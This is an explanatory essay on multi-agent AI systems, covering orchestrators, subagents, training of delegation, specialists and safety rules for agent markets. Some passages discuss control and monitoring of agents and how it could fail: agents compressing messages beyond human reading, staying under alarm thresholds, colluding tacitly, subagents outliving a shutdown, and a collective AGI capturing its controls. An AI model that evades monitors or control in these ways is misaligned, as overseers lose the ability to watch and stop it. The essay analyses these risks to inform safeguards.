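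A reader who commented on Ngo's essay doubted that there is a sharp natural line between one AI and several, just as there is none between small planets and large lumps of ice. One of the reader's tests is to imagine cutting all the cables between two groups of computers. If both groups would keep pursuing goals, they were separate AIs. By this test, an orchestrator and a subagent would count as two, because the subagent could keep reconciling the accounts until it finished. But the test may count one system as several. When surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of a patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy, each half can respond to some things on its own, yet few people conclude that the patient had been two people before the operation.

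The same reader proposed a scale of similarity in place of a yes-or-no answer. The scale starts with identical copies at the same moment, followed by copies that share a past but have since had different experiences, copies with the same weights but no shared past, and finally models with different designs. This scale suits software better than the word "individual" because developers can copy an agent halfway through a job.

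The right criterion depends on the purpose. Someone predicting errors needs to know which agents share weights, while a court needs to know who made the decision. For a claim of general intelligence, it makes sense to count everything the system needs to produce its results, including any people who steer it. On that basis, the 99.9% score belongs to Astra with its adapter, and the Navier–Stokes proof belongs to a project that people partly directed.

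### What the choice means for safety

Ngo asks whether a collective AGI would be more or less dangerous than a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work, and compares the two in four respects.

The first is interpretability, meaning how well people can understand what a system is doing. Members of a collective have to send one another messages in a common language, which people might be able to read, while the modules of a single AGI may exchange signals that have no meaning outside the system. Developers could also limit how much the members send, so that they share only the important points. The reader who proposed the cable test objected that AIs under such a limit would compress their messages until they looked like random noise.

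Recent evidence gives some support to both. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its game notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which people could still work out. They could not read the private reasoning that the adapter preserved, so the more successful arrangement was also less transparent. The volume of messages is another obstacle. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, which would take a person more than ten months to read at one every ten seconds without sleeping.

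Training fits the modules of a single AGI tightly together, which makes them efficient but hard to rearrange. Ngo thinks a human with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. A group of agents loses some of that efficiency but can reorganise itself, for example by changing which agents check the others' work. This flexibility could help the group correct its mistakes, but it also creates a risk that the group could become more capable without its developers' involvement.

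Retraining is easier for a single AGI, because developers can train it on a new objective in the same way as on the old one. In a collective, it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a joint result. Suppose one agent at the pump company starts learning a better way to record invoices, but its early attempts confuse the agent that pays the invoices. The whole group's results get worse, so the first agent learns to abandon the new method. Ngo thinks this problem could be particularly serious for a collective made of copies of an AGI that learned to work alone.

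The last point of comparison is goal-directedness. A collective may pursue any one goal less single-mindedly, because its members may have different goals. But competition between them could have the opposite effect, as when rival companies each take risks that none would have chosen alone. Ngo concludes that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the members, and that it is unclear which design is safer when the training is the same. His comparison leaves out Drexler's main safety argument, that separate systems can check one another's work. Such checks work best when the systems are independent, because a copy of a central system reviewing its plans would have the same blind spots.

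### Rules for a market of agents

If general intelligence can emerge from trade between agents, testing each agent separately will not be enough. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the rules of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance.

The market rules contain most of the new ideas. Agents would trade inside a sandbox, a closed environment whose connections to the outside world are all known and guarded. Each agent, including any created by another agent, would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-risk job, an agent would deposit money, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, one group of agents began to take over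 the available computing power. Agents would also pay for the nuisance they cause, so one that filled a shared database with near-duplicates, slowing everyone's searches, would pay a higher fee than one that added something new.

Several of these rules would also restrict a central system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent creating new agents unusually fast could trigger a quarantine. They also want whoever can stop an agent to be able to stop every task it has delegated. Otherwise, shutting down the orchestrator might leave its subagents running.

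The case for four layers depends on their failing for different reasons. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten, and the failures are independent, all four together miss one in 10,000. If all four miss the same events because they share a weakness, they still miss one in ten, as one layer would. Tomašev and colleagues say the layers' failures must be largely uncorrelated, but AI overseers that run on the same few models as the agents they watch would probably share some of those agents' weaknesses.

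Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other problems. The market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, and every connection that allows this can also let harm out. Human checkers may face more decisions than they can review. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating with each other, and agents might coordinate on something worse in the same way. Agents may also learn to stay just below the level of activity that triggers an alarm, so Tomašev and colleagues want some alarms kept secret.

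More seriously, the rules apply only to agents that trade in the market. The 10,000 agents that solved Navier–Stokes worked inside one company, where no agent had to buy another's help. Tomašev and colleagues focus on networks that nobody planned, and reply in part that developers who build such a group deliberately can add safeguards as they go. But this leaves the safety of the most capable groups to the companies that run them.

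Even an open market would need someone to keep the register of identities, operate the circuit breakers and decide who forfeits a deposit. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture these controls and use them against everyone else. Their alternative to a single controlling intelligence therefore still needs some central control, and they don't fully answer who would guard against its misuse.

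## How does a central system create and direct other agents?

In systems built in 2025 and 2026, starting a new agent usually involves no new training. The orchestrator writes a short request describing the agent it needs, and the harness starts a new instance that fits the description.

### Four fields and two actions

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe every agent by four things:

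Φ = (I, C, T, M)

- I is the instruction, which gives the goal and how to tell whether the agent has reached it.
- C is the context, meaning the results of earlier work that the agent needs.
- T is the set of tools it may use.
- M is the model it runs on.

In the notation used earlier, I and C together make up the starting context *c*, and choosing M means choosing the weights *w*. The harness enforces T by refusing to run any other tool.

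The orchestrator, AOrchestra, has only two actions. Delegate(Φ) starts a subagent with those four fields and returns its report, and Finish(y) ends the job with the answer y. AOrchestra cannot search the web or open a file, so it depends on its subagents for any new information.

Other designs are less strict. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the orchestrator use tools itself, so it has to decide whether each job is worth delegating. Delegation is probably worthwhile for reading three annual reports, whose full text would otherwise fill the orchestrator's context, but not for looking up one share price. *SearchSwarm* (2026) divides the work by type, with a prompt that assigns searching to subagents and "the core reasoning" to the orchestrator, because subagents can misread their sources.

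### One financial report from start to finish

Tomašev and colleagues describe a financial report for which agent A directs agents B, C and D, and this example can show the whole cycle. Suppose the pump company is considering buying a valve maker and asks A for a report on the valve maker's finances. Tomašev and colleagues give only the agents' jobs, so the other details here, including the token counts, are illustrative.

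First, A works out which jobs depend on which. No agent can extract figures from the annual reports until another has found the reports, so A starts B alone, then C, then D. A writes a brief for each agent. In Wu and colleagues' system, a brief contains a limited objective, the relevant evidence found so far and the requirements still to be met, so the subagent can work without the orchestrator's full history.

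| Agent and tool | Receives from A | Works through | Returns to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, web search | The company's name, the years needed and what to look for (400 tokens) | Search results and web pages (90,000) | The locations of three annual reports and a summary of market news (1,200) |
| C, document reader | Those locations and a list of figures to extract (500) | Three annual reports (180,000) | A table of figures with page numbers (1,500) |
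| D, code interpreter | C's table, the market news and instructions (2,500) | Programs and their output (12,000) | Growth rates, profit margins and a chart (800) |

The subagents process 282,000 tokens in total and return 3,500 to A, or about 1%. Neither A nor D ever has the annual reports in its context.

A then checks the results. D has calculated that the valve maker's revenue rose by 25% in the last year, from £80 million to £100 million, but B's summary describes a flat market. A cannot resolve this from its own context, so it starts another agent, gives it the page number and asks what period the £100 million covers. The heading on that page gives the period as fifteen months, because the company had changed the end of its financial year. £100 million over fifteen months is equivalent to £80 million over twelve, so revenue did not grow. C had copied the number correctly but left out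 the heading.

A revises its plan, delegates the calculation again with the corrected figure, and writes the report. It found the mistake only because two subagents' reports disagreed. If B had found no market news, the 25% would probably have gone into the final report.

In Wu and colleagues' system, a "local verifier" checks every subagent's report before the orchestrator receives it, and sends back any report that does not cover the brief or lacks evidence. A "global verifier" does the same for the final answer. Both are instances of the model that did the work, so they may repeat its mistakes. C's table would also look correct to a local verifier unless the verifier's evidence included the fifteen-month heading.

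### How well AOrchestra works

Ruan and colleagues tested AOrchestra with Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, as both orchestrator and subagents. They compared it with other agent software running the same model.

| Test | AOrchestra | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA: questions that require web searches and reading files | 80% | 66% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: jobs on a computer's command line | 53% | 34% |
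| SWE-Bench Verified: faults in real software projects | 82% | 64% |

The improvement was expensive. AOrchestra cost an average of $0.79 per GAIA task, while a simple single agent cost $0.07 and scored 49%.

AOrchestra's lead was much smaller in a later test. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, ran it with the same model, and it scored 76.4% on GAIA, while a simple single-agent program called Mini-SWE scored 75.2%. Mini-SWE had scored only 58% in Ruan and colleagues' test, so much of AOrchestra's original advantage may have come from how the competing programs were set up.

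Ruan and colleagues also tested how much context an orchestrator should pass on. On 50 GAIA questions, they gave subagents either no context, the orchestrator's entire context, or a selection the orchestrator made. They report scores of 86%, 84% and 96%. But their results by difficulty level add up to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, which would be 84%, 84% and 92%. Either way, the selection did best, though a lead of four questions out of 50 could be luck. Their explanation is still plausible. A subagent without context lacks clues from earlier steps, and one with all of it has to work around irrelevant material.

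### What it costs to make a specialist

An orchestrator can make a subagent a specialist in four ways, which differ greatly in cost.

**Instructions** need the fewest resources, only a few hundred tokens. The orchestrator's prompt in *MS-Eval* (2026) lists three types of subagent: a Coder that writes files and runs commands, an Explorer that only reads, and a Planner that breaks down complicated jobs. If someone wants three separate monthly summaries, for example, the prompt recommends starting three Coders at once. Instructions can direct a model's abilities but add little to them. Telling an agent it is an expert in valve patents does not give it knowledge of them that its training left out.

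**Context and tools** can supply what the model lacks, such as the text of the patents or a program for searching them. The subagent uses tokens to process every extra document, and somebody has to connect each tool and decide who may use it. Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026), in *OptAgent*, set up the tools and permissions in advance for a system that manages energy use in buildings. They provided 72 tools and wrote "agent cards" for 11 specialists, each listing a role, permitted tools and limits. People can inspect a fixed list like this before the system runs, but it covers only the jobs its designers foresaw. AOrchestra instead chooses the combination for each job, though only from tools that people have already connected.

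**A different model** changes the subagent's abilities as well as its price. AOrchestra scored 80% on GAIA at $0.79 per task with Gemini 3 Flash subagents, and 68% at $0.14 with DeepSeek-V3.2 subagents. The cheaper version is a sensible choice for jobs where mistakes are easy to spot. To choose well, the orchestrator needs information about what each model is good at, but in *SwarmBench* (2026) it has only a short description of each, based on public information. *Orchestral AI*, by Roman and Roman (2026), describes software that saves a conversation with one company's model and continues it with another's, so changing models need not mean starting again.

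**Further training** usually takes the most resources because it changes the weights. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) describes three agents that research questions on the web: one runs searches, one opens pages and one finds text within them. Each is a separately trained version of the same small model. Training them requires many examples of the work, computing time, and storage for three sets of weights, and engineers may have to repeat it when a better base model appears. The agents have no orchestrator and bid against one another for control of the next step, so specialists trained this way do not need a central system to direct them.

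The first two ways require so few resources that an orchestrator can use them for a one-off job. Training makes sense for work that recurs thousands of times. The pump company might train a model to recognise faults from the sound of its pumps, but not to assess one valve maker.

### Subagents that create their own subagents

The same four fields describe the orchestrator. It is an orchestrator because its tools include Delegate, so a subagent given Delegate can create agents too. AOrchestra gives Delegate only to the orchestrator, but Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier system, THREAD, whose subagents can start others to solve parts of their own problems.

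In the financial report example, C might not be able to fit 180,000 tokens of annual reports into its context window. With Delegate, it could start three agents, give each of them one annual report of about 60,000 tokens, and merge their tables into one. A would still receive a single table and might have no record that the three agents existed.

If A creates five subagents, each of them creates five more, and each of those creates another five, there are 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents, but A communicates with only the first five. Anything that an agent at the bottom finds must pass through three reports to reach A, and the fifteen-month heading was lost in one report.

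Such a tree also needs a limit, or subagents could keep splitting up a badly worded job. Feng and colleagues describe an orchestrator that gives each subagent a goal, context, tools and a budget. If a subagent's own helpers had to draw on that budget, the tree would stop growing when the budget ran out.

### Learning to delegate

A model can orchestrate other agents from a prompt alone, but training improves its performance. Ruan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model, as the orchestrator and Gemini 3 Flash for the subagents. It scored 57% on GAIA. They then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 2,000 recorded examples of Gemini orchestrating, and its score rose to 68%. The average cost per task also rose, from $0.36 to $0.68, partly because the trained model made more attempts.

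Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning doesn't need a good orchestrator to copy. The model tries many tasks, and training makes the choices that led to good results more likely. With several agents, it is hard to tell which one deserves the credit, a problem Ngo raised about collectives. If the report on the valve maker had gone out with the false 25% growth rate, penalising every agent would have made B's useful way of searching less likely. If A had corrected the figure, rewarding every agent would have encouraged C to leave out headings.

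#### Kimi K2.5's agent swarm

For its model Kimi K2.5, the Chinese company Moonshot dealt with this problem by training only the orchestrator (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026). It kept the subagents' weights fixed and treated their reports as outside information, like web search results, so it didn't have to work out which subagent deserved credit.

It still had to prevent two bad habits. An orchestrator may do everything itself because delegating is hard to learn, which Kimi Team call "serial collapse". Or, if training rewards it for creating subagents, it may create dozens with nothing useful to do, which they call "spurious parallelism". Their reward has a term for each:

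r = λ₁ · r<sub>parallel</sub> + λ₂ · r<sub>finish</sub> + r<sub>perf</sub>

Here r<sub>parallel</sub> rewards creating subagents, r<sub>finish</sub> rewards subagents that complete their jobs, and r<sub>perf</sub> measures the quality of the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on r<sub>perf</sub>.

Kimi Team also limited the number of "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents that take 10, 20 and 60 steps, the total is 1 + 60 = 61 critical steps. Dividing the same 90 steps equally reduces the total to 1 + 30 = 31. Adding a fourth subagent lowers the total only if it takes work from the slowest one, so the limit gives the orchestrator a reason to divide the work evenly.

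Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and 78.4% as a swarm of agents. A single agent that cleared old material from its context scored 74.9%, so most of that gain did not require a swarm. On WideSearch, a test of collecting large amounts of information, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

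The swarm could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, and Moonshot has not published the full training method, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives the limits for the next version, K2.6, as 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. More subagents do not necessarily produce better answers. The trained orchestrator in *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) created more of them as tasks became more complex, but this did not always help it beat a single agent. Moonshot has since moved on to Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

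#### Giving credit to each report

Keeping the subagents fixed avoids the credit problem but prevents them from improving. Wu and colleagues train the orchestrator and subagents together and use another model to judge each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A subagent is not penalised for a helpful report when the team fails, or rewarded for a harmful one when the team succeeds. B would therefore not be penalised for C's missing heading.

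They compared this method with two others, starting each time from the same partly trained model:

| Training method | BrowseComp score | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting point | 72.5% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.4% | 422 |
| Both, with the same credit for every agent | 71.0% | 323 |
| Both, with credit adjusted for each report | 73.5% | 244 |

Accuracy rose only one percentage point from the starting point, so the greater benefit is that the agents needed about 40% fewer critical steps. Training only the orchestrator made the results worse, but this does not show that Moonshot's method fails, because Wu and colleagues did not use its extra rewards for creating subagents and finishing jobs.

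In their method, the judging model can recognise a misleading report because it is given the correct answer to the question. This limits the method's use in office work. Nobody has a correct answer for the valve maker's prospects, for example, so a judge would have to rely on the evidence alone.

### Changing a subagent while it works

In AOrchestra, the four fields stay fixed until the subagent reports back. If D discovers on its third step that some of the valve maker's accounts are in euros, and D has no exchange rates, it has to guess, stop or keep trying until it runs out of steps. A could then start a replacement, but the replacement would begin without D's unfinished work.

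Feng and colleagues published a remedy in October 2026. Their system, POrchestra, lets a subagent pause at any point and tell the orchestrator its progress, what is blocking it, what change it wants, and the evidence for the request. The orchestrator can change the subagent's goal, context, tools or budget, or shut it down. If the subagent continues, it keeps everything in its context. D could ask for exchange rates and carry on from its third step.

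To test this, Feng and colleagues took tools away from subagents mid-task. The system recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. They also had the orchestrator intervene at regular intervals. More frequent interventions helped the agents adapt, but could interrupt work that was going well and lower overall success.

The benefit was largest where circumstances changed during the task. GAIA2 simulates a personal assistant's work, where an e-mail reply, for example, may change what the assistant has to do next. With Gemini 3 Flash, POrchestra scored 53.9% on GAIA2, compared with 46.9% for a simple single agent and 39.8% for AOrchestra. On the original GAIA, POrchestra scored 78.2% and AOrchestra 76.4%.

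The requests also help with the credit problem, because they show what was wrong with a particular delegation. If D asks for exchange rates, A should perhaps have supplied them at the start. If D needs a new goal because the finance director has changed the assignment, A did nothing wrong. Feng and colleagues have the model sort requests in this way and turn the avoidable ones into advice. The model then reconsiders its original decision with the advice in its context, and training moves the decisions it makes without the advice towards those it makes with it.

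They trained a small orchestrator that had already learned from examples, using this method and rewards for final results. Its score rose from 72.4% to 77.9% on GAIA and from 43.8% to 49.2% on GAIA2. With rewards for final results alone, it reached 76.1% and 46.1%, so the advice added about two points on GAIA and three on GAIA2.

A subagent can ask for help only with a problem it has detected. D would notice a missing exchange rate because the calculation could not go ahead. C had no such signal when it left out the fifteen-month heading, so it would have returned the same table without asking for help.

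### How much of the central picture exists

Much of the imagined central system already works. An orchestrator can create agents for jobs nobody planned in advance, choose their models and tools, run hundreds of them at once, change their assignments midway and shut them down. Training can make it better at these tasks. It is unclear whether an orchestrator can take in enough information to direct everything well, since A worked from about 1% of what its subagents processed.

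These systems start work without being asked only in a limited sense, because a person supplies the task in each one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the most independent of them, an orchestrator with up to 15 active agents. It is prompted to keep looking for publishable results, and to think of new ideas when the current ones run out, until someone interrupts it or it reaches its usage limit. The orchestrator chooses its own projects within the research task that a person gave it.

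The agents' lasting memory consists of files. The same prompt contains instructions for the agents to record useful findings in a shared folder, including failed attempts that could help later, and to have fresh subagents check the results. A new agent can use those notes only if it opens the right file and has room for it in its context. If A recorded that the valve maker had changed its financial year, next year's agents could avoid the same mistake.

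None of these systems retrains a subagent during a job. An agent that can run programs could in principle start a training run, but it would need good examples of the work, enough computing power, and a way to check that the new version was better and had not lost other abilities. For C's mistake, it would be far quicker to add a line to the instructions asking for the period each figure covers.

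## Why would a general intelligence use specialists?

Even if the central system at the pump company could do every job itself, it might create a narrower agent to read the contracts because the specialist might do the job better, more cheaply, or while the central system is busy with something else. Each reason calls for a different kind of specialist. An agent that outperforms the central system usually needs different weights or tools, a cheaper one needs to run on a smaller model, and one that works in parallel can be an exact copy of the central system with its own instructions.

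### When one model has to compromise

*Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the most ambitious argument that specialists perform better. Training a single model on many tasks minimises its average error across them. If the tasks need different weights, the model ends up with a compromise that is ideal for none of them, which the paper calls the "Average Trap".

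Suppose a model has only one weight, which sets how formal its writing is on a scale from 0 to 10. Replies to customers are best at 2 and contracts at 8, and the error on each is the square of the distance from its best setting. If both tasks count equally, training sets the weight to 5, with an error of 9 on each. If the error on contracts rises three times as steeply, training sets the weight to 6.5, and the error on customer replies goes up to about 20. Two specialists, set to 2 and 8, would have zero error on their own tasks.

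Liao and colleagues expect this penalty to grow as a model takes on more varied tasks, so it would be greatest for AGI. But a real model also receives the request as input, so the same weights can produce both formal contracts and friendly replies. Two tasks conflict only if no single set of weights does both well. That becomes less likely as models get larger, and in their next argument Liao and colleagues assume a model large enough to fit all its training data.

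### A router with ten specialists

That argument compares the single model with a router, a program that sends each input to one of several specialists. Liao and colleagues estimate the ratio of their errors as

specialists' error ÷ single model's error ≈ K · N<sup>(1/D − 1/d)</sup>

- K is the number of tasks, each with its own specialist.
- N is the total number of training examples.
- D is the number of dimensions the single model has to cover, meaning the independent ways in which its inputs can vary.
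- d is the largest number of dimensions in any one specialist's task.

The number of examples needed to cover a space grows quickly with its number of dimensions. Ten examples can cover a line at intervals of a tenth of its length, but at the same spacing a square needs 100 and a cube 1,000. In this theory, halving the error takes 16 times as much data in 4 dimensions and about a million times as much in 20.

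With K = 10, D = 20 and d = 4, the exponent is 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.2. At 10,000 examples the ratio is about 1.6, so the single model has the lower error. The two errors are equal at 100,000 examples. The ratio falls to 0.63 at a million and 0.16 at a billion, where the specialists' error is about a sixth of the single model's.

Two problems with the formula make these numbers unreliable. First, it uses a rate of learning of N<sup>−1/D</sup>, but the theorem that Liao and colleagues cite gives a slower rate, N<sup>−1/(D+2)</sup>. Correcting this favours the single model. Second, the formula adds up the errors of all ten specialists, although each input goes to only one. Averaging the errors instead favours the specialists, even after accounting for each one training on a tenth of the data.

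| Training examples | Published formula | With the theorem's rate | With that rate and averaged errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| 1 million | 0.63 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| 1 billion | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

The specialists gain in every column as the data grows. That trend comes from the assumption that the single model has to learn in 20 dimensions while the specialists learn in four.

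### What the formula assumes

Liao and colleagues assume that the single model learns none of the structure that separates the tasks, but they also describe each task's inputs as varying in only a few ways. A new recording of a pump resembles earlier recordings of pumps, and the company has no inputs halfway between a recording and a contract. Even a crude program that copied the answer from the most similar training example would benefit from this structure, because as data is added, the distance to that example shrinks at a rate that depends on d. If the single model benefits too, D in the formula becomes d, the exponent becomes zero, and extra data no longer favours the specialists.

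The formula also assumes near-perfect routing. Suppose a general model fails at 6% of jobs and the right specialist fails at 2%. If the router sends 5% of jobs to the wrong specialist, which fails at all of them, the specialists' overall failure rate is 6.9%, higher than the general model's. Liao and colleagues calculate separately that for a router based on a neural network, the chance of a wrong choice grows with the square root of the number of specialists. A hundred times as many specialists would therefore make mistakes ten times as likely, unless the router also had a hundred times as many training examples. Liao and colleagues reply that agents can collect almost unlimited examples by working and observing the results. This is realistic for invoices, but not for a one-off report on a valve maker, because nobody finds out whether another specialist would have written a better one.

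Finally, the formula gives the single model no benefit from learning tasks together. Liao and colleagues allow the penalty to shrink as tasks share more structure, but not to become a gain. In practice, training on one task can improve performance on others. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, trained a small general model on questions about the shapes of 1,000 proteins, such as whether two parts of a chain touch. Its average accuracy on ten other reasoning tests rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. Training on shuffled answers lowered the average slightly, so the gain depended on the answers being correct. A model from a different family gained nothing from similar training.

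Two months later, the same lead researchers reported the opposite effect in *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). After they taught a general model to produce protein structures, its score on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. Goldfeder and colleagues call such harm "negative transfer" and expect it when tasks compete for a model's capacity. Whether learning about proteins helps or harms a general model evidently depends on how its developers teach it, so a theory that allows only for harm can't settle the question.

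Liao and colleagues extend their argument to agents that pass work to one another. They multiply each agent's error by a number that reflects how strongly the final answer depends on it. In the report on the valve maker, C's missing heading distorted D's growth rate and could have changed A's conclusion. Liao and colleagues recommend placing checks after long chains and before critical decisions. They conclude that, with enough data, specialists still do better as long as the multipliers add up to a finite number. If that number is large, however, specialists may need more data than anyone has.

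### Specialists inside one model

A single model can also do its own routing. In a design called mixture of experts, some layers of the network contain many sub-networks, known as experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. If *x* is the network's internal representation of that piece, the layer's output is

*y* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *g*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) · *E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)

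where *E*<sub>i</sub> is expert *i* and *g*<sub>i</sub> is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it does not pick. A layer with 64 experts might use two at a time, so the model can store far more than it has to compute at each step. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and the experts need not correspond to jobs that a person would recognise, such as accounting or law.

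Liao and colleagues say the success of these models supports their theory. They add that separate agents can do more because they have their own parameters, reason over many steps and use tools. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise argue that apparently general models perform best through "internal specialization". Both interpretations are reasonable, but they weaken the case for creating separate agents. If the problem with a single model is that its tasks interfere with one another, developers can reduce the interference inside the model.

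The theory also doesn't explain why many orchestrators use subagents that run on the same model as the orchestrator, since only their instructions, tools or fresh context can give such subagents an advantage.

### Paying less for routine work

Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason for using specialists, which holds even if they perform no better than a general model. The most capable models are "prohibitively expensive" for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to produce many specialised models, along with routers to choose between them.

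Suppose a large model processes the pump company's invoices without mistakes for 20 cents each. A small model processes them for 1 cent each but gets 2% wrong, and each mistake costs $5 to correct. Including corrections, the small model costs 11 cents per invoice. If training it cost $9,000, the savings would cover that after 100,000 invoices.

If both models' prices fall by 90%, the large model costs 2 cents per invoice and the small one about 10 cents, because correcting a mistake still costs $5. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that specialised models may remain slightly cheaper even if the best general models become much less expensive. A slightly lower price is worthwhile only if the specialist is almost as accurate.

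A cheaper model can also be a general one. AOrchestra cut its costs by more than 80% by running its subagents on DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, although it also completed fewer tasks. Cost is a reason to use a smaller model, and specialised training is one way to make that model accurate enough.

### General models in protein design

General models have often caught up with systems built for one purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat those built on expert knowledge. But they distinguish expert knowledge from focus. Using AlphaFold as their example, they argue that a system for predicting protein shapes will still benefit from concentrating on proteins, even if its developers need to know less and less about them.

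OpenAI has built both general-purpose and specialist models. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model OpenAI trained on protein data. The company later released GPT-Rosalind for biology research. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, this specialist beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on only six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, a test that covers reviewing literature and designing laboratory procedures.

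OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, presented on 24 November 2026, describes general-purpose models designing new proteins with reasoning and ordinary code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences meant to fold into those shapes and helped choose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of the candidates, and 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding.

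凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, shows that 18 of the 35 successes involved one of the five targets.

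In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote sequences itself, redesigning the binding loops of six small antibodies. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70%) still attached to their target. This was easier than designing a binding protein from scratch, because the original antibodies already worked.

Computer tests allow a more direct comparison between general and specialised models:

| Task | General model from OpenAI | Specialised model |
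|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed piece of structure | Internal research model: 43.7% | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | Proteina: 17.1% |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein | GPT-6.2: 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |

According to 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the first of these tasks, so the result depends on which general model is compared. oaoage adds that some benchmark scores may partly reflect memorised data, and that the models are still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence.

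These results suggest that a broad model does not always perform worse than a specialist. GPT-6.2 also ranked the effects of mutations on protein stability better than the older GPT-5.6, scoring 0.57 against 0.41, without becoming a protein specialist. However, the first laboratory experiment tested a team that included specialised models. Without trials of unscreened designs, it is unclear how much of the 10.9% success rate depended on those models.

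### Working in several places at once

Parallel work requires extra instances, but they can be as general as the central system. For example, the roughly 10,000 agents in the group that proved the Navier–Stokes result ran on one general model.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one model could avoid some of the friction in human organisations. The copies can exchange information very quickly, and a coordinating agent could in principle communicate with every worker directly, without layers of managers.

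The part of a job that can't be divided among agents limits the gain in speed. If an annual report takes one agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours go on planning and combining the results, nine agents can finish it in 20 hours. Ninety agents need 11 hours, and no number of agents can finish in less than 10.

### As the central system improves

A better central system would still need parallel workers. Even if it became ten times faster, ten copies could finish ten separate jobs sooner than one copy could. Of the reasons to delegate, this one weakens least as the central system improves, but it justifies creating copies rather than specialists.

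A general intelligence could still save money by using small specialised models for easy jobs. Once a small model processes invoices without mistakes, a more intelligent system cannot process them any better, so using it only makes sense if it is just as cheap to run. The number of such jobs may grow, because a capable central system could write training examples for small models and check their work.

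Better performance is the least durable reason for a general intelligence to use specialists. Specialists keep an advantage where they have data, tools or a design that the central system lacks, as specialised models apparently still do in predicting protein structures. But a specialist's lead can disappear with the next general model. OpenAI's internal model beat RFdiffusion on a task where GPT-6.2 had fallen just short.

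A specialist may remain useful even after the central system becomes better at its task, because the two do not make all the same mistakes. For example, a separately trained screening model might reject some bad protein designs that a copy of the central system would approve, even if the screening model is less accurate overall.

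## Can one system hold enough context to direct all the others?

A central system can direct its helpers well, whether they are copies or specialists, only if it has the right information. The orchestrator that wrote the report on the valve maker read about 1% of the text its subagents processed, and it nearly reported growth that had not happened. If it had read the annual reports itself, the heading that gave the fifteen-month period would have been in its context. The mathematical argument for giving the central system all the information is sound, but it assumes that the system uses a long context as effectively as a short one.

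### Why the full context beats a summary

Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C the full context, and M a summary that someone writes from C alone. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose the valve maker's revenue is as likely to have been flat as to have grown. The annual reports settle the matter, so I(Y; C) = 1. A table that gives £80 million and £100 million without the periods they cover might fit both possibilities equally well, and then I(Y; M) = 0. Checking the table's arithmetic or passing it to a better model cannot recover the missing bit. Someone has to go back to the annual reports.

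This rule is the data processing inequality, and it applies to decisions too. Anyone who has C can write the summary M, ignore everything else and decide as a reader of M would, so the best decision from the full context is at least as good as the best decision from the summary.

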